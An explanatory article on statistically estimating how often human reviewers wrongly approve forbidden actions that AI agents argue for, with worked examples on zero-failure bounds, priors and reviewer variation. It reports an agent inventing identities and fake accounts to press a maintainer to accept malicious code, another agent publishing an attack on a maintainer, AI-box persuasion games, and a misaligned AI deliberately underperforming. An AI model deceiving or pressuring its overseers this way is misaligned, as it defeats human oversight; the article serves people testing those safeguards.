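# Estimating how often human approvers fail against persuasive AI from small numbers of trials

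## What is being tested and what is being estimated

Many organisations that let AI systems act on their own, for instance by changing software, moving money or sending data, require a person to approve the riskier actions. This person is called the reviewer, or approver. The requirement protects against a faulty or hostile system only if the reviewer refuses the requests that should be refused, and the system can argue for their approval.

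An organisation can test its reviewers by staging persuasive AI arguments for actions they should reject and counting how often they approve. But few people hold the job, and their time is expensive. After a dozen staged attempts, a reviewer may no longer behave as they would in ordinary work, and the most damaging approvals may be rare. So someone usually has to draw conclusions from a few tests on a few people, often with no failures at all.

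### One trial from start to end

Suppose a company runs an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step work with software tools) on its internal systems. A test team writes a request that company rules clearly forbid, such as copying a customer database to an outside server. The AI presents the request to a reviewer, gives reasons for it and answers questions. As in the normal job, the reviewer can read the logs, look up the rule, call a colleague or leave the request until tomorrow. After some minutes, the reviewer approves or refuses. The team has disconnected the request from the real server, so no data moves either way. Afterwards, the team explains what happened and asks what the reviewer noticed.

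A trial is one reviewer facing one attack. An attack is one planned attempt by an AI to persuade a reviewer to approve a request that the reviewer ought to refuse. If the reviewer approves the request, that is a wrongful approval, and "failure" here always means a wrongful approval. Refusing a request that should have been approved is a false refusal. A reviewer who refuses every request never fails in this sense, but is useless as a reviewer.

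The request must have a right answer that the testers know for certain. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on the people who judge AI arguments, lists several requirements for a good test case, including that the experimenters know the truth from a separate source, that the false answer is plausible, and that the judge can check at least some of the facts. Its example of a useless case is a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The judge has nothing to check, so the verdict doesn't measure their judgement. Testers must therefore record what the reviewer in each trial could look up and whom they could ask.

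The attack has to be strong, because thirty refusals of a weak attack are poor evidence about how approvers would respond to a strong one. The same paper warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might suggest that honesty wins, when more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

What counts as approval also needs a definition. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an AI agent on video. Letting the video play on counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Under that rule, a participant who has stopped paying attention counts as approving everything. In a system where unanswered requests lapse, the same participant would count as refusing everything and appear very cautious.

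The debrief is partly a matter of fairness to the reviewer, but it also helps explain failures. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about a question in theoretical computer science in which the lay judge sided with the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a table of results, this would look like any other failure, but a debrief would show that the test case was badly explained, which calls for a different remedy from gullibility.

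*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it for at least five exchanges with a model instructed to push one side or, in the comparison group, read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again, faced choices that appeared to involve their own money, and were debriefed with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The participants were members of the public on crowd-working platforms, and none of them was responsible for guarding anything. The study measured changes of mind and commitments, which are related to wrongful approvals but are not a substitute for measuring them.

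### Where the idea comes from

Security teams have long attacked their own organisations to find weaknesses before an enemy does, a practice known as red-teaming. People can be a weakness too, so many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many click.

An early version with an AI in the attacker's role dates from 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought they could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware and simply refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, while the other person played the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper did not let him out, he would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. By his own account, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out both times and later won one of three more games.

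The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game left the gatekeeper almost no power to check anything. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, could not consult real friends, and had to accept the AI player's word for the result of any test. Both players also promised never to reveal the conversation, so nobody else could learn from a debrief. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. Three releases in five games prove that release can happen, but they do not establish a 60% failure rate for any identifiable group of people.

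*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes doing this systematically, with an AI as the attacker. The plan is to train one AI, in a secure setting, to convince people of both true and false statements. A second AI studies the conversations to identify the manipulation in them, and a third learns to warn people when it recurs. The cycle then repeats, with people now receiving the warnings, until the first AI finds no new ways to manipulate people. The preferred subjects are the people who actually oversee the AI, tested during their normal work without their knowing that deception has become more likely. The essay acknowledges that these people have little time to spare. A misaligned AI might also perform badly on purpose if it knew what the exercise was for. Researchers have since tried part of this plan in the laboratory. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI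 assistant trained to mislead three-person teams in a trivia game worsened their results.

Red-teaming of this kind looks for weaknesses to repair, so a single successful attempt is useful however many failed before it. Estimating how often reviewers fail, by contrast, requires a count of every attempt, including those the reviewer rejected, and a stopping rule that does not depend on the results so far. If a team keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, its last attempt is always a reviewer failure, so treating the run as an ordinary sample gives a biased estimate of the failure rate.

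### What a failure rate belongs to

The failure rate is the probability of a wrongful approval in a trial. Each rate applies to a particular combination of reviewer or pool (all the reviewers who may receive a request), kind of attack, AI model and working conditions. If a company reports a failure rate of 3% and its ten reviewers share the work equally, each of them might approve 3 in every 100 forbidden requests, or nine might never fail while the tenth approves 30 in every 100. The same figure could also come from many attacks that never work and one that nearly always does.

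Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the setting matters. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in three fields and three countries. It was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. On every measure in every field, the results differed between at least two of the countries, and 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed a significant difference. Some of the gap between fields may arise because the researchers measured the model against information cards, and the cards in the health experiment were unusually persuasive.

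We also cannot infer the failure rate from the AI's behaviour. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often.

Working conditions are easier to overlook. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three set-ups for supervising an AI agent. For the same seven actions, its model estimated approval rates of about 40%, 46% and 67%, so the rate can differ considerably between set-ups even when the list of actions stays the same. The analysis was exploratory, and the rates include all approvals, whether or not they were mistakes. In the set-up with the highest rate, participants had first written their own permission rules, and the rate covers only the actions that those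 rules passed on to them. The comparison therefore cannot show that writing rules made anyone laxer.

The number of requests in a working day also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic have both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, in which people who get used to confirmation prompts start approving without looking, is a core vulnerability. How a reviewer handles three requests in a quiet test room may therefore not predict how the same reviewer handles the two-hundredth request of the week.

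### Estimates, intervals and independence

Nobody can tell how often a drawing pin will land point up by looking at it. The probability is the share of point-up landings in a very long run of tosses, but a run that long is impractical, so we estimate the probability from a shorter one. If the pin lands point up in 9 of 30 tosses, the natural estimate is 9/30, or 30%. The pin's real probability is fixed, but the estimate varies from one set of tosses to the next, and another 30 tosses might produce 7 or 12 point-up landings.

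A 95% confidence interval is a range of probabilities that fit the result reasonably well. For 9 landings in 30 tosses, a standard calculation gives about 15% to 49%. The "95%" describes the method. If many people each tossed a pin 30 times and calculated a range this way, at least 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true probability, and those whose ranges missed it would have no way of knowing. With ten times as many tosses, 90 landings in 300, the estimate is still 30%, but the range shrinks to roughly 25% to 35%, about a third as wide.

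Someone who relies on a safeguard cares mostly about the top of the range. Statisticians can put the whole 5% risk of error at that end, which makes the interval one-sided. Its upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the stated confidence.

This arithmetic assumes independent tosses, meaning that the result of one toss does not change the chances of another. That is reasonable for a single pin. If we instead draw six pins from a box of many different makes and toss each five times, we again have thirty tosses, but the question is now about the box. A pin with a heavy head keeps landing point up, so its second toss adds little to what we learned from the first. We would learn more about the box by tossing thirty different pins once each.

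Reviewers resemble the six pins, with the added complication that they remember earlier attacks and talk to each other. A reviewer who recognises a staged attack will read later requests with more suspicion and may warn a colleague.

### The six-reviewer example

Suppose a company has six reviewers. Over some weeks, its test team stages five attacks on each of them, scattered among ordinary requests. The reviewers refuse the forbidden request in all thirty trials. The observed share of failures is therefore 0 out of 30, and somebody proposes to report a failure rate of 0%. The company needs to answer four questions before it reports that figure.

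- How high could the rate still be? If the trials were independent and the true rate were 3%, thirty refusals out of thirty would turn up about 40% of the time, so a clean record hardly counts against 3%. Larger samples run into the same difficulty at lower rates. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* considers a random sample of 100 cases and expects it to catch manipulation that happens more than 1% of the time. At exactly 1% the chance of catching at least one instance is only 63%. At one in a thousand, which would still mean 1,000 successes in a million tasks, the sample would contain nothing about nine times in ten.
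- Are the thirty trials really thirty? They come from six people, and if the team used the same five attacks on everyone, from five attacks as well.
- Would two signatures help? If each of two reviewers failed 3% of the time and their failures were independent, both would fail together on about 1 request in 1,100. But an argument that has just convinced one sensible person may well convince the next.
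- Is this rate the right number at all? It is an average over six people. An AI that can choose whom to ask needs only the weakest of them, and one that can come back every day for a month gets far more than five attempts.

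## What zero or few observed failures can show

Thirty refusals in thirty trials leave open how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose for now that the trials are independent and equally risky, although six people tested five times each will probably not behave like that. Call the failure rate p. A reviewer then refuses with probability 1 − p, and thirty refusals in a row have probability (1 − p)^30, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

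(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The company can therefore report a failure rate of at most 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would end with no failures.

The interval in most introductory textbooks is useless when no failures are observed. It extends a fixed number of standard errors on either side of the observed share, and the standard error is the square root of share × (1 − share) / n. When the share is zero, so is the standard error, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In *Detecting a single event*, a teaching note on medical statistics, Bland instead uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact chance of each possible number of failures in n independent trials. His table gives an upper limit of 12% for thirty trials with no failures, while the calculation above gives 9.5%. The two differ only by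 convention, because Bland uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at the top rather than 5%.

### The rule of three

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n. Cook derives this "rule of three" in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* by taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For thirty trials the rule gives 10%, slightly above the exact 9.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read, or plan to report, that an operation has a complication rate of zero.

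The rule also shows what a lower bound costs. Each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many trials, all of them clean.

| Upper bound wanted | Failure-free trials needed | Trials for each of six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 |

At one staged attack per working day, establishing an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate would take about two years, and a bound of 0.01% would take about twenty. Long before then, the reviewers would have realized that attacks were being staged.

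Counting messages instead of trials barely changes the upper bound on how often a reviewer fails. If the AI sends five messages in each of the company's 30 trials and the reviewers refuse all 150, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% per message. A reviewer who receives five messages, each with an independent 2% chance of success, approves the request 9.6% of the time, which is about the same as the 10% bound from counting the 30 trials. One of Cook's readers raised the same issue about a proofreader who counts clean sentences instead of clean pages, and Cook replied that changing the unit of the data also changes the unit of the conclusion.

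### How often a bad pool passes

We can also assume a true failure rate and calculate how often a test would show no failures. If reviewers fail 5% of the time, the probability of no failures in thirty trials is 0.95^30, or 21%. So if five companies with equally fallible reviewers each ran thirty trials, about one would see no failures and might well announce that result. The chance of seeing no failures is 74% at a true rate of 1%, and still 4% at a true rate of 10%.

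Bland uses this calculation to plan studies. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one event that occurs in 1% of trials, a researcher needs about 229 trials. With thirty trials, the chance is that high only if the true rate is at least 7.4%. A six-reviewer test is therefore a reasonable way to find out that reviewers are bad, but it is of little use for distinguishing good reviewers from excellent ones.

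### When one or two reviewers fail

Suppose one of the thirty trials had ended in a wrongful approval. The observed share is 3.3%. The upper bound is the failure rate, p, at which one failure or none would happen only 5% of the time. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)^30. Exactly one failure can happen in any of the thirty trials, so its probability is 30 × p × (1 − p)^29. Setting the sum to 0.05 gives p = 14.9%. Statisticians call a range built this way an exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. The same method gives an upper bound of 19.5% for two failures and 23.9% for three.

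A failure also sets a lower bound on the failure rate. A true rate of zero is still possible after thirty refusals, but a single failure rules it out and raises the lower bound (again at 95%, one-sided) to 0.17%. The company can now put the failure rate between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 7, which is a wide range.

Each failure means the company needs many more trials to reach the same bound. With one failure, it would need 49 trials to reach the bound that thirty clean ones gave it, and 473 instead of 299 to get below 1%. This creates a temptation to explain the failure away because the reviewer was tired or the request was badly worded. Excluding that trial would lower the bound from 14.9% to 9.8%.

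### Some real gatekeepers

In a few tests and one real attack, a gatekeeper had to approve or refuse a request from someone making a false case. The counts are tiny, but they show what the formulas produce from so little data.

For the three releases in Yudkowsky's five role-plays, the exact bounds are 19% and 92%. Even that range assumes a fixed number of games with comparable gatekeepers, and neither condition held. Yudkowsky restricted the game to people who favoured keeping a powerful AI in a box and said they could not imagine being talked out of it. In the last three games he played people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he won, and he stopped after losing two in a row.

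Others have since played the game and written about it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a win for the AI player, while the player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Adding these games to the total would be a mistake because the person playing the AI is different and people choose which games to write up.

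The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested officials whose job is to refuse dangerous requests. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), its investigators set up three fictitious companies, rented empty premises for them and applied for licences to hold radioactive material in a quantity just below the level at which stricter controls begin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that the applications went to one of the commission's regional offices and two state regulators in the first half of 2015, and that each application used a different company name and different key staff.

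Two applications failed because officials scrutinized the company during a site visit. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and GAO got its licence. GAO then obtained commitments from sellers that would together have given it enough of a material suitable for a "dirty bomb" to reach the more dangerous category. One approver failure in three applications puts the failure rate between 1.7% and 86%.

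That result is nearly useless as an estimate, but the exercise succeeded as a search for weaknesses because it exposed a specific lapse, which the regulator then addressed with training. A later GAO test targeted the sellers. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* records that two of them accepted orders backed by counterfeit licences, although GAO never took delivery, and that a third order did not go through because somebody recognised the forgery. Two failures in three trials give bounds of 14% and 98% on the failure rate. The sellers were checking a document, whereas the officials were judging a company, so pooling the two tests into three failures out of six would not estimate the failure rate of either group.

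The attacker in the third case really was an AI. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given the models open internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

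AISI made 122 runs in that evaluation to test the models. Most went as intended, and very few touched anyone outside the institute. Only one maintainer is known to have faced this attack and decided on the code, so n is 1, not 122. The equation then becomes 1 − p = 0.05, and a single refusal puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 95%. Even a maintainer who approved malicious code 95% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing this result.

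The maintainer also had help from a student in Texas, who had found the malicious code and posted a warning before the maintainer closed the request, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued with the student and used a second false account to support its case, and he doubted his conclusion until he ran the code in an isolated environment. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he had thought he was arguing with a human. The only trial we have therefore involved a maintainer who had already received a correct warning, and an unaided maintainer could fail more often.

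| Test | Wrongful approvals | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, first two games | 2 of 2 | 22% | 100% |
| Yudkowsky, all five games | 3 of 5 | 19% | 92% |
| GAO, licence applications | 1 of 3 | 1.7% | 86% |
| GAO, orders with counterfeit licences | 2 of 3 | 14% | 98% |
| Open-source maintainer | 0 of 1 | 0% | 95% |

Each bound in the table is one-sided, at 95%.

Cases from the news are hard to use as extra trials. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on his character, as he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He had closed the request routinely, under a policy that requires a human who understands any new code. The pressure came only afterwards, so his refusal doesn't show how he would have decided under pressure.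 Published incidents are also a biased sample, because maintainers write about refusals that lead to quarrels but can't report being fooled if they never find out. For that reason alone, a failure rate computed from published incidents would probably be too low.

### Starting from a prior

The 95% describes the method, so an upper bound of 9.5% does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 9.5%. Most people who have to make a decision still want a probability. Bayesian statistics can provide one, but it requires a starting assumption. The analyst writes down how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test (the prior), then uses the results to update those probabilities (the posterior).

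The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, a curve described by two numbers, a and b. This prior carries the same information as having already seen a failures in a + b trials. After thirty refusals, a stays the same and b grows by 30, so the chance that the next trial fails is a / (a + b + 30).

People who want to assume as little as possible often use one of two priors. The uniform prior (a = 1, b = 1) makes every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The last two rows below are invented examples of priors based on earlier experience.

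| Prior | 95% chance that the rate is below | Chance that the next trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Jeffreys | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| As if from 2 failures in 20 earlier trials | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| As if from 1 failure in 100 earlier trials | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both considered neutral, but after a run of trials with no failures, the uniform prior gives almost twice the probability that the next trial will fail. Winkler, Smith and Fryback examined this disagreement in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using symmetric beta priors whose parameters range from 1 (the uniform prior) down towards 0. After ten trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. After twenty, it can still be as high as 13.3%. They conclude that no prior is neutral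 when the count is zero, and that analysts should use one that reflects what they know.

Winkler and colleagues use the example of a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old risk, but nobody seriously expected the new agent to be that much worse. They choose a prior centred on the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, that 95% limit falls to 0.11%.

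They also object to reporting an upper bound in order to be "conservative", because doing so can make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms. A cautious analyst would use the upper bound for the false alarm rate, 3/13,000. This puts her chance of being ill below 2%, because a positive result means less when false alarms are more common. Using the average of a posterior based on the available medical information gives 5.3%.

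Similarly, suppose the company can replace the six reviewers with an automatic filter known to pass 5% of forbidden requests. A cautious manager who compares 5% with the reviewers' upper bound of 9.5% would buy the filter. But under the uniform prior, there is an 80% chance that the reviewers' failure rate is below 5%, so the filter is probably the weaker safeguard.

Combining upper bounds can also give too high a result, a criticism made in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose two departments each have thirty clean trials, and the company wants an upper bound on the chance that at least one forbidden request gets through when each department receives one. Combining the separate bounds gives 18.1%, while pairing the trials and treating them as thirty clean pairs gives 9.5%. The first figure is so much higher because it assumes bad luck in both departments at once.

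The argument for informed priors is convincing for the contrast agent but weaker for reviewers. Winkler and colleagues point out that the neutral priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a drug reaction but less so for a person facing a very persuasive AI, given that Yudkowsky got out in three of five trials. Radiologists also had years of records on the old agent, while a company whose reviewers face a new model has no such records. Its prior would come largely from opinion, quite possibly that of people who would like the system approved. The 9.5% bound does not depend on any opinion about the rate, so it is a better figure to show a sceptical outsider. A company could reasonably report the bound together with a posterior and the prior behind it.

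### Very low rates

Some approvals could do so much damage that a 1% failure rate would be intolerable. If a company claims its reviewers fail once in ten thousand attacks, how much do thirty trials without a failure support the claim?

After the test, the probability that the failure rate is 0.01% or lower is 0.3% under the uniform prior and about 6% under the Jeffreys prior. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

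Suppose the true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.01%, and we think both are equally likely. The probability of thirty refusals in thirty trials is 97.0% at the higher rate and 99.7% at the lower. This result therefore raises our belief in the lower rate only from 50% to 50.7%, so thirty trials barely change what we believe about rates this low. We would need more than 3,300 trials without a failure to reach odds of twenty to one in favor of the lower rate.

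Engineers have faced this problem with software that must almost never fail, such as the programs that control aircraft. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that no practicable amount of testing could establish the reliability required of such software. Even modest predictions from clean trials are uncertain. With a uniform prior, thirty clean trials give only a 51% chance that the next thirty will also be clean.

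If a prior rests on solid evidence of another kind, it can reasonably determine most of the estimate, though Winkler and colleagues would say that the analyst should then present that evidence. The estimate is then only as reliable as that evidence, and there is not much of it yet for reviewers.

A more practical response is to stop requiring reviewers to achieve a failure rate of 0.01%. AISI remarks that in several of its cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A company could add such a barrier, for instance a server that blocks bulk copying even when a reviewer has approved it. If reviewers let through 1% of attacks and the barrier fails to stop 1% of those, only one attack in 10,000 does harm. Supporting each of these rates takes 299 trials without a failure, and the barrier's trials can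 be automated and run overnight. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the barrier is no more likely to fail on attacks that fool people than on other attacks, which the company would also have to check.

### From a rate to a number of failures

A failure rate is the chance that a single attack succeeds, but a company faces many attacks. The results for three failure rates are below, assuming that reviewers receive a hundred forbidden requests, each argued as persuasively as those in the trials.

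| Failure rate | Expected wrongful approvals in 100 attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 9.5 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |

These are a hundred attacks, but most requests in an ordinary working day are harmless. If one request in fifty is an attack, a hundred attacks are spread over 5,000 requests. How long that takes depends on how busy the AI is and how often it attempts an attack.

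The top row is a pessimistic forecast because it uses the highest failure rate consistent with the six-reviewer test. Using the uniform prior's posterior average rate of 3.1% in the same formula still gives a 96% chance of at least one wrongful approval. That is also too high, because using only the average ignores the possibility that the true rate is very low and all hundred attacks fail. Averaging the chance over every possible rate, weighted by its posterior probability, gives 76% with the uniform prior and 52% with the Jeffreys prior. On either figure, a company with a perfect record in thirty trials is more likely than not to have a wrongful approval in the next hundred attacks.

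Holding that chance to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the six reviewers would have to complete 5,841 trials, nearly a thousand each, without a failure.

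## Differences between reviewers

The 9.5% upper bound was calculated as if every trial carried the same risk, but some people are easier to persuade than others. The bound is still valid if the six reviewers handle every request, but not if they are a sample from a larger staff.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, draws the same distinction for software that sorts texts into categories. Researchers usually test such software on several texts from each of a number of people, and it may be more accurate on one person's writing than on another's. If the software will be used on texts by new writers, the people in the test are a sample, and the margin of error has to allow for which people happened to be included. This isn't necessary if the software will only ever sort texts by the people in the test.

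### When the six are the whole pool

Call the six failure rates p1 to p6. The first reviewer gets through five trials without a failure with probability (1 − p1)^5. The test ends with no failures only if all six reviewers do the same, which has probability

[(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p6)]^5

When several positive numbers have a fixed average, their product is largest if they are all equal (10 × 10 is more than 8 × 12). The product in the brackets is therefore at most (1 − average p)^6, and the chance of a clean test is at most (1 − average p)^30, which is the formula used for the 9.5% bound. If the six reviewers' average is above 9.5%, the chance of thirty refusals is below 5%, however much their failure rates differ.

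Suppose five of the six reviewers never fail and the sixth approves 57% of forbidden requests, which makes the average 9.5%. The sixth reviewer refuses five times in a row with probability 0.43^5, or 1.5%. Six identical reviewers with the same average would have a 5% chance of showing no failures in five trials each, so failures are easier to detect in the uneven pool.

This average gives each reviewer equal weight, as the test did. If one person handles half of all requests, the company's real failure rate depends heavily on that person, and the 9.5% bound no longer applies to it. We also can't infer much about any single reviewer from the average, which matters if the AI can choose whom to ask. If one person refuses all five requests, the upper bound on that person's failure rate is still 45%.

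### When the six stand for a larger pool

Now suppose the company has several hundred reviewers and drew these six at random. (A company with only six reviewers is in a similar position if it wants a figure that will still apply after some of them have left.)

If 10% of reviewers approve whatever the AI argues for and the other 90% never give in, the average failure rate is 10%. A randomly chosen reviewer has a 90% chance of completing five trials without failing, because the result depends only on which kind of reviewer was chosen. If every reviewer instead had a 10% chance of failing each trial, that chance would be 0.9^5, or 59%. With six reviewers completing five trials each, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.9^6, or 53%, in the divided pool, but only 0.9^30, or 4%, in the uniform one.

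Milder differences have a similar but smaller effect. If every reviewer has a failure rate of 10%, each has a 59% chance of getting through five trials without a failure. If half the reviewers have a rate of 0% and half have a rate of 20%, the average rate is still 10%, but a randomly chosen reviewer has a 66% chance, because the first half always get through and the second half do so 33% of the time. In general, the average of (1 − p)^5 over a pool is at least (1 − average p)^5, so a clean test is weaker evidence about a varied pool than about a uniform one.

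If each reviewer either always fails or never fails, the last four of a reviewer's five trials add no information. Thirty trials then count as six, and if no failures are observed, the upper bound is the solution of (1 − p)^6 = 0.05, which is 39%. No mix of reviewers gives a higher bound, because a reviewer's chance of passing all five trials is never larger than their chance of passing one. A company that doesn't know how its reviewers differ can therefore still report 39% as an upper bound, if it chose the six at random.

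Testing 30 randomly chosen reviewers once each would bring the bound back to 9.5%, because the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer refuses a single attack is 1 minus the pool's average failure rate, however much its reviewers differ.

### Measuring how much reviewers differ

Most pools presumably lie between these extremes. Statisticians often describe them with the beta-binomial model, in which each reviewer has a fixed failure rate and the rates across the pool follow a beta distribution. The same two-number curve served as a prior for thirty clean trials, but there it expressed uncertainty about one rate, while here it describes real differences between people. *bayes4psy* (2019), a software package for psychologists, uses the model for people solving a task, and *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) uses it for control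 groups whose results vary between experiments.

If the two numbers are a and b, the average failure rate is a / (a + b). The intraclass correlation is

r = 1 / (1 + a + b)

The parameter r is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between reviewers. It is 0 if all reviewers have the same failure rate and 1 if each of them always or never fails. If the average failure rate is 10%, a randomly chosen reviewer who has just failed will fail the next trial with probability 10% + r × 90%. That is 16% if r is 0.07, 28% if r is 0.2 and 55% if r is 0.5.

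When each reviewer faces m trials, the variance of the number of failures is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the trials were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Leslie Kish described it in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood, who tend to give similar answers. Dividing the total number of trials, n, by the design effect gives the effective number of trials:

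n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In the six-reviewer example, n is 30 and m is 5. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 and the effective number is 30/1.8, or 16.7. Using 16.7 in place of 30 in the formula for the upper bound gives 16.5%. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* proposed a similar modification for surveys in which very few people give the answer of interest.

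| Intraclass correlation r | Effective number of trials | Upper bound from the effective number | Upper bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.07 | 23.4 | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 16.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 25.9% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 39.3% | 39.3% |

The third column is an approximation. The effective number gives the correct variance, but the bound after a test with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none, which can differ between pools with the same variance. The last column uses the exact probability from the beta-binomial model. For five trials on each of six people, the approximation is cautious.

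The last column assumes that reviewers' failure rates follow a beta distribution, but nobody knows whether they do. Suppose r is 0.2. If some reviewers never fail and all the others share one rate, the upper bound is 14.6% instead of 13.4%. If a fifth of reviewers either always fail or never fail and the rest share the average rate, it is 11.7%. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* describes the same problem with complications of anaesthesia, which are uncommon and vary between hospitals and doctors. The distribution assumed for those differences affected how often the confidence intervals contained the true rate.

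That paper also warns that the average failure rate can differ greatly from a typical reviewer's. In a beta-binomial pool with an average of 10% and an r of 0.2, half of the reviewers fail less than 4.3% of the time. A manager who judges the pool by a typical reviewer will therefore expect fewer wrongful approvals than it produces.

### A phishing test on 19,789 employees

Choosing a row of the table requires a value for r, and estimating r requires testing many people several times each. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails collect such data. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a campaign of this kind run at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, between January and October 2023.

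The centre sent each of 19,789 employees one fake email in each of eight months. The employees knew that such tests took place but not when. Employees failed a test if they clicked the link in the email. The centre used ten emails, or lures, and randomly assigned employees to four groups that received them in different orders.

| Lure | Share who clicked | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the vacation policy | 30.8% | 17,923 |
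| Change to the dress code | 27.7% | 4,954 |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.6% | 17,676 |
| New building evacuation rules | 10.3% | 17,359 |
| Docusign document | 9.6% | 23,526 |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.2% | 18,438 |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% | 15,683 |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% | 14,691 |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% | 12,720 |
| Outlook password reset | 1.8% | 4,931 |

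The best lure was seventeen times as effective as the worst. "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate," two members of the team said in a conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025).

The study mainly tested whether training works. A fifth of the employees saw only an error page if they clicked. The others saw one of four kinds of training page, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, perhaps partly because over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who had recently completed the centre's compulsory yearly security course did no better than those who had completed it long before. Because the effect of training is weak, we can treat all the employees as one pool without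 much error.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. After eight months, 56% (11,077 people) had clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice, 9.8% at least three times and 3.5% at least four times. One person failed every test.

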